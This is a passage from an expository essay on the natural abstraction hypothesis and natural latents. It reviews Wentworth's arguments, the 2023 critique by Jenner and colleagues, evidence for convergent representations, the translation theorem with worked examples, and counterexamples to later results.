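Wentworth's reason for expecting them to do so starts with a gas in a sealed container. Suppose someone measures the position and velocity of every molecule precisely. Each collision magnifies the measurement errors. If it makes them ten times larger, fifteen collisions cancel out fifteen extra decimal places of precision, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second. Soon the only measured information that helps to predict the gas is its total energy, number of particles and volume. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one of Wentworth's posts on the mathematics, gives the average energy as its example of information that chaos does not wipe out.

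Even a much more intelligent observer could do no better than use the same few quantities, unless it knew the starting state almost perfectly and had the computing power to simulate every collision. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world in general also has good small summaries, and many different minds learn the same ones.

A gas is a very favorable case because physical law conserves its energy exactly, whereas no law conserves what dogs have in common. Wentworth proposes that the general properties of dogs play a role similar to that of energy, because they are the information that one dog gives about others, while a particular dog's coat pattern is like the path of a single molecule.

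Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed the work and found several claims inside the hypothesis, which readers often run together:

- **Good summaries exist.** Engineers can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track voltages, then ignore exact voltages and track logical ones and zeros.
- **Minds learn the same ones.** Every mind ignores most of what happens, and what different minds keep comes from one fairly small pool. They need not all keep the same part of it.
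- **The summaries are roughly discrete.** A gear's speed and its temperature are both natural, but an arbitrary mixture, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature, is not.
- **Humans and AI models both use them.** A general-purpose mind can also pick up ones it lacks, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples.
- **They consist of redundant information.** Anyone can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of it, but not the motion of one atom from atoms far away. Wentworth's theorems mostly concern this claim.

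Almost everyone accepts that good summaries exist, but the claim that concepts are discrete gets too little attention, given how much the alignment plan depends on it. If concepts shade into one another, an AI's nearest equivalent of honesty might differ slightly from the human one, and by Wentworth's own account of Goodhart's Law, strong optimization turns a slight difference into a large one. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that no theorem then supported discreteness, and none showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions. Nayebi's corollary has since filled a small part of the second gap.

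### Evidence that minds converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues popularized the idea of convergence as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that as AI models become more general, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers had been looking for such convergence for a decade, with mixed results.

Jenner and colleagues list findings on both sides. Separately trained image networks often develop similar circuits, have neurons that respond alike and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Image generators have formed recognizable concepts of trees, and the chess program AlphaZero has formed concepts that human players use. But Li and colleagues found in 2014 that some features appeared in one network and not in others. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized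 differently. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on group theory problems learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and sequence of data.

That last result looks the most damaging, because the networks differed so little. But Wentworth's argument concerns physical environments in which chaos erases most information, and it does not clearly apply to group theory. The test is therefore strong evidence against the view that networks always converge, but weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

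Comparisons with animals are similarly mixed. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, but only some animals have these neurons arranged in the pinwheel patterns found in parts of the visual cortex. This suggests the function is more widely shared than the layout. Nayebi cites studies that matched artificial networks to brain areas for vision, hearing, movement, memory and language, and a 2025 comparison of artificial agents with the whole brain of the larval zebrafish.

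Most of this evidence has the weakness that the training data already reflects human choices. Image generators learn from pictures of things people chose to photograph, and language models learn from text that already divides the world into human concepts. A network that learns "tree" from such data may be copying a human choice, so its success is weak evidence of what an AI would learn from raw observation.

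This objection largely doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. But AlphaZero had the same task as human players, to win at chess, and Nayebi's corollary leads us to expect convergence when systems share a task. The match with zebrafish is also hard to explain by human photographs or text. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers found the same concepts in systems that shared neither human data nor a task.

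The other objection is that useful summaries depend on the observer. A gardener divides plants into flowers and weeds, but a botanist with no garden has little use for the distinction. Wentworth can accept some of this, since the hypothesis allows different minds to use different concepts from a common pool. The hypothesis would be harder to defend if changing an observer's purposes gradually changed the concepts themselves, because then there would be no fixed pool.

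A newer theory called condensation tries to establish when this happens. It deals with latent variables, which a mind uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. According to *A Summary of Condensation*, some latent variables may simply reflect a learner's starting assumptions and how it was built, and the theory gives conditions under which two agents will or won't use the same ones. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that the theory starts from agents who agree about certain observations, such as instrument readings, and tries to show that under further assumptions they also share abstract concepts. This aim is more modest than proving that minds converge in general, and it treats the observer's contribution as something to calculate.

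### Whether human values are natural abstractions

If human values were natural abstractions, alignment could be fairly easy. Most capable AI systems would learn them without special effort, and Jenner and colleagues summarize Wentworth as thinking that even crude methods of pointing a system at them might then work. If only ordinary concepts such as trees and people are natural, interpretability still becomes easier, but engineers cannot count on the system having learned a concept of human values that they can point it at.

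The objection about love and humor, raised against Wentworth's 2025 plan, counts against the more hopeful view, but human minds are part of the world that an AI has to model. Under the hypothesis as Jenner and colleagues describe it, even things that people invented, such as cars, can be natural abstractions. Billions of people feel love in broadly similar ways, so information about it turns up in many places, as information about dogs does. Learning what love is would help an AI predict what people write and do, whether or not the AI can love anyone.

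The objection is stronger for edge cases of these concepts. An AI could learn to predict which jokes people laugh at without knowing what they would find funny after a lifetime of reflection, or in a society unlike any that has existed. Alignment depends on such cases, and past human behavior contains little information about them. People also disagree much more about values than about trees, so what they have in common may be too limited to serve as a goal.

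Wentworth has said his best answer is that people value variables in their own models of the world, such as their friends or their music. This makes abstraction relevant to values, but it doesn't imply that values are themselves natural abstractions, because two minds could have identical concepts of friendship and music and still rank them differently. Even an AI that understood human values perfectly would have no reason to pursue them unless training or retargeting gave it one.

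### Experiments and interpretability

Wentworth has called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and he initially developed the mathematics to make testing it practical. He wrote in April, September and December 2021 as though experiments were close. In their March 2023 review, Jenner and colleagues worried that there had still been no major test. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks learn the same concepts, and were unsure that Wentworth's project was much nearer to a test than two years before.

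Wentworth replied that he runs experiments to learn something about the right answer, not to produce an impressive proof for other people. The previous summer he had run some fairly simple checks on small networks trained to read handwritten digits. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. He was still unsure about the details for which it is hardest to know whether an experiment measures the right thing.

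This is a reasonable way for one researcher to decide what to do next, but it is less satisfactory as an answer to the reviewers. Nobody else can weigh evidence that Wentworth hasn't shared, and a claim about all minds needs tests that could count against it. One of the reviewers later wrote that Wentworth's posts had been "wildly more optimistic" about the work than the reviewer was, and that there was less discussion of natural abstractions than in 2023.

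Interpretability researchers have gone ahead without a theory of abstraction, and Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how far they can get. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It was having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already monitored its products with systems based on such tools.

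Wentworth can cite the first result as support. He had warned that researchers who choose convenient units will struggle to explain a network, and the team did struggle, although a network may be too complicated for anyone to explain in full. The second result is harder to reconcile with his view. He had written that it is "approximately-useless" to interpret part of a network as a phrase in natural language with no clear mathematical structure behind it, and Anthropic now relies on tools that translate internal activity into natural language. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

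## Natural latents: the mathematics and what it has delivered

Wentworth has been trying to define natural abstraction mathematically since about 2020, and he has revised his definition several times. He started from the idea behind the gas example, that an abstraction is the information about one part of the world that still matters far away. In 2021 he made this precise in the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

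Suppose each player passes on two bits. One always gets through correctly, and the other has a 10 percent chance of flipping at every step. The message starts with 2 bits of information about the original. After one step it has 1.53 bits, after two steps 1.32, and after ten steps 1.01. In the limit, only the information in the first bit remains.

The theorem covers any chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Information about the start can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so the loss at each step must approach zero. Any information that remains far along the chain therefore passes from link to link almost intact.

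The information that survives depends on which chain through the world one picks, so Wentworth next tried a definition that needs no chain. In this definition, one picks a variable at random from a collection, erases its value, draws a new one from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. A fact recorded in only one variable disappears when that variable is redrawn, but a fact recorded in several survives because the others restore it. Wentworth called the facts that survive "redundant information."

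### The criticisms of 2023

In 2022 Wentworth described the core theory of natural abstraction as "80% nailed down". Jenner and colleagues disagreed in a review the following March. Their review also included the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth had published about a year and a half earlier.

One complaint was that the theorems concerned infinite limits. A turning gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise destroys that information long before it reaches another galaxy. A theorem about information that is never lost therefore leaves out most of the abstractions people use. Soares met the same problem when he tried to apply the theorem on redundant information to windows. The theorem required infinitely many variables, and he protested that there are "only finitely many windows". Wentworth accepted the criticism and later said that the finite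 case had been harder than he expected.

The definitions also depend on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. If we describe the system by the particles' positions, either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could just as well describe the system by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the center of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives the world a preferred division into local patches. The reviewers were doubtful, because physicists use centers of mass all the time.

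A third problem was that information theory ignores how information is encoded. An abstraction could be present in two minds and still be infeasible to translate between them, like the secret behind a one-way function. Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had been his main subject for the previous month.

The reviewers also thought Wentworth had claimed too much. He had called it "basically proven" that most physical systems have a small summary at long distances, although no theorem addressed the summary's size. He conceded that he had been overexcited. He had also mentioned a proof about the mathematical form of these summaries, but by 2023 he had found that the proof was wrong and thought there was an 80 percent chance that the result itself was false.

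Wentworth defended his loose proofs by arguing that making an idea rigorous too early can lock in the wrong definition. This defense is reasonable for work in progress, but it fits poorly with telling readers that the theory is 80 percent finished.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell are much more careful in their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. The two models make identical predictions but explain the observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

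Two conditions matter. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the observations are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies redundancy if each observation alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), or equivalently H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Alice and Bob each want to explain everything that connects the observations, so each must use a latent variable that satisfies mediation.

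The central result is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Let Λ satisfy mediation, and let R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability that R then equals some value r. Given Λ, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent and each equals r with probability p, so both equal r with probability p². Since both equal r exactly when R does, p = p², so p is 0 or 1. R can therefore take only one value for each value of Λ.

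If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors simply add up:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

The translation theorem follows in both directions. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it satisfies redundancy, and Bob's satisfies mediation, so Bob's determines hers. Conversely, suppose Alice's is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable satisfying mediation he picks. Bob may pick X₁ itself, because once X₁ is fixed it provides no further information about X₂. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. It therefore satisfies redundancy, and since it already satisfied mediation, it is natural. If both agents use natural latents, each latent can be computed from the other.

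The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable contains the information in Alice's concept, but not that it represents the concept separately. For example, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, which contains Alice's concept only in the sense that a photograph of a dog contains the dog's breed. Engineers who want to retarget an AI need a separate concept that they can find and edit. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for why a system would have one. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited memory would tend to store it.

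### Three worked cases

Let X₁ be the pair (S, A) and X₂ the pair (S, B), where S, A and B are separate fair coin flips. S is a natural latent because anyone can read it from either pair, and the pairs are independent given S. Bob might use the whole pair (S, A), which also satisfies mediation, but S is still a function of it.

Now let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. All four combinations of 0 and 1 can occur, so f₁ and f₂ must both equal the same constant. But a constant fails mediation because X₁ and X₂ are not independent, so no exact natural latent exists. The same holds whenever every combination of values is possible, unless the observations are independent.

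Two obvious approximations are a constant and X₁ itself. The constant misses mediation by I(X₁;X₂), about 0.53 bits. X₁ satisfies mediation but misses redundancy by H(X₁|X₂), about 0.47 bits, because X₂ leaves that much uncertainty about X₁. Both errors are large, since the two variables share only about half a bit of information. Harwood, who works on natural latents with Jeremy Gillen, points out that one of these two methods is always available. In the family of examples for which they published results, a numerical search for better functions of the observations found little improvement.

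The paper's own numerical example has more data. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The paper's general bound doubles the larger redundancy error, so the bias must determine that median to within about 0.12 bits. Adding the two errors (0 and 0.058), as in the formula above, gives a bound of about 0.058 bits.

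The size of that error makes sense. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 percent of the time, and her uncertainty is then at most 1 bit.

### Counterexamples and repairs

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), that one natural way to relax this assumption fails. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of a million random bits. Alice thinks X₂ is a copy of X₁, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated. Bob is certain they are unrelated. Alice's natural latent is the whole string and Bob's is empty, so they differ by a million bits. But if Bob is right, Alice's model predicts at most 50 bits worse than his, because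 it gives his view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. So nearly equal predictions, measured assuming Bob is right, don't guarantee nearly equal concepts. The gap is much larger if Alice is right, since Bob's model then predicts about a million bits worse than hers.

A more serious problem arose with latent variables that are not functions of the observations, such as a coin's bias, which nobody can compute exactly from a finite number of flips. For such cases Wentworth and Lorell use a weaker form of redundancy, in which X₂ adds no information about Λ once X₁ is known, and vice versa. The bias does not fully meet even this standard. One batch of 1,000 flips gives about 4.4 bits of information about it, and a second batch adds about half a bit. Larger batches don't remove the error, because doubling a large number of flips always adds about half a bit.

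In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, part of an attempt to show that any latent variable of this kind can be replaced by a function of the observations that is nearly as good. They claimed that redrawing the latent variable using X₁ alone would increase the redundancy error at most ninefold. In October Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample, and further examples showed that the increase could be arbitrarily large. The proof used an approximation that works when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1, but it established only that both probabilities were small. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their numerical tests and mistaken them for rounding errors.

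They soon put the chance of a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory at more than 80 percent. Some of the theory was recoverable. At the end of October Lorell proved a version of the theorem that measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, but was unsure whether this was the right measure. When Harwood described the work with Gillen, the larger claim was still unproved, though in their tests the best function of the observations had at most about twice the error of the best latent variable of any kind.

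The theorem in the September 2025 paper doesn't depend on the failed result. It works for two windows, which resolves the old complaint about infinite limits, and it comes with full proofs and explicit error bounds. But Wentworth had said in *The Plan − 2024 Update* that natural latents "basically solved" the problem of approximation, and the events of 2025 show that this was premature.

### What the theorem leaves out

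The choice of variables is as much of a problem as before, because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and it gives no method for choosing the division. In the example of the two particles, they could agree on every prediction and still find different natural latents because one of them used the center of mass as a variable.

The problem of encoding also remains. If a one-way function scrambles Alice's latent variable into Bob's without losing information, the theorem counts the two as equivalent, although nobody could feasibly compute hers from his.

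Other readers doubt that redundancy is the right condition at all. No single atom of a dog reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. In a precisely built machine, even a large part might be compatible with several different states of the whole. In the simplest case, neither of two random bits alone helps to determine whether they match. Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday abstractions. He suggested requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms be enough to recognize the dog. But he noted that one can construct variables that meet this condition even though no smaller sample reveals the information. He hopes to exclude such constructions by limiting how much information each variable can hold.

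There may also be too many natural latents. Adragna, a research fellow in agent foundations, points out that any subset of a collection of dogs has shared properties of its own. Ten dogs form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Which of these groups should an AI form a concept of? One possible answer is that the natural latents worth learning are those that cover much more of the world than others. But people also have concepts of very local things, such as a friend or a particular song, and care about many of them. Soares suspects that the abstractions a mind notices depend heavily on how it is built, how it was trained and what it wants. If so, the theorem could be true but help little in predicting an AI's concepts.

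### From theory to practice

Wentworth thought that building a product would show how well the theory worked, because users would quickly notice if it failed. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, hoping that these would match human concepts well enough for a user to, for example, move one person's head. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, the editor didn't work very well, and they learned little about why. They came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

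The same post says they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome for AI below 50 percent, largely because he had given up hope that the wider field would soon progress faster.

Wentworth also warned that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models was probably deeply confused. He prefers image models because text is already a high-level human description, whereas a network trained on images has to learn to identify objects. Some interpretability researchers objected that text is cleaner and maps more easily onto concepts people understand. Wentworth answered that this convenience hides what he most wants to explain, which is how a mind gets from raw data to concepts. That is a good scientific reason to study images, but the focus on images also means that little work has connected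 the theory to language models, the systems companies are now deploying as agents.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* explains why Wentworth and Lorell are looking for a further result. Natural latents show what information has to pass between parts of a system but reveal much less about how to represent it. For a gas, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables without giving the law that relates them. They also don't show how to generate a realistic small patch of a system from its high-level summary. The representation question is largely the encoding problem that Jenner and colleagues raised in 2023, so a central part of the theory was still missing nearly three years later, and the figure of 80 percent now looks far too high.

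The reader who accused Wentworth of generalizing from too few examples objected specifically that natural latents treat a particular object, such as a chair, and a category, such as trees, as the same kind of thing. A chair's position is a natural latent over its parts, while the general properties of trees are a natural latent over large groups of trees. A single definition that covers both could mean that the theory is deep or that it ignores an important difference. Successful applications would help decide which, but so far there are none.

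### Help from AI

AI could now prevent some of the mistakes in the mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer could check. The conjecture that Gillen and Harwood were working on looks much easier than those problems, and it is stated precisely enough for such a system to work on. As early as October 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved one step of their repair after an evening's conversation with a language model.

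Wentworth expects only modest gains from this because people's own understanding would probably remain the main bottleneck, as he also argued in *The Plan − 2024 Update*. Lorell's uncertainty about the error measure is a small example. An AI could prove theorems about either measure, but someone has to decide which one captures what it means for two minds to share a concept.

Fast proofs would still help with that decision, because researchers could find out within hours where a proposed definition breaks down. But they would have to check that the AI had tested the right thing. One reader had a language model write a program to look for counterexamples to Lorell's theorem. The program found none, but the reader admitted they had not read the code. Faster proofs would also not have helped much with the image editor, where the difficulty was working out what the failure meant.
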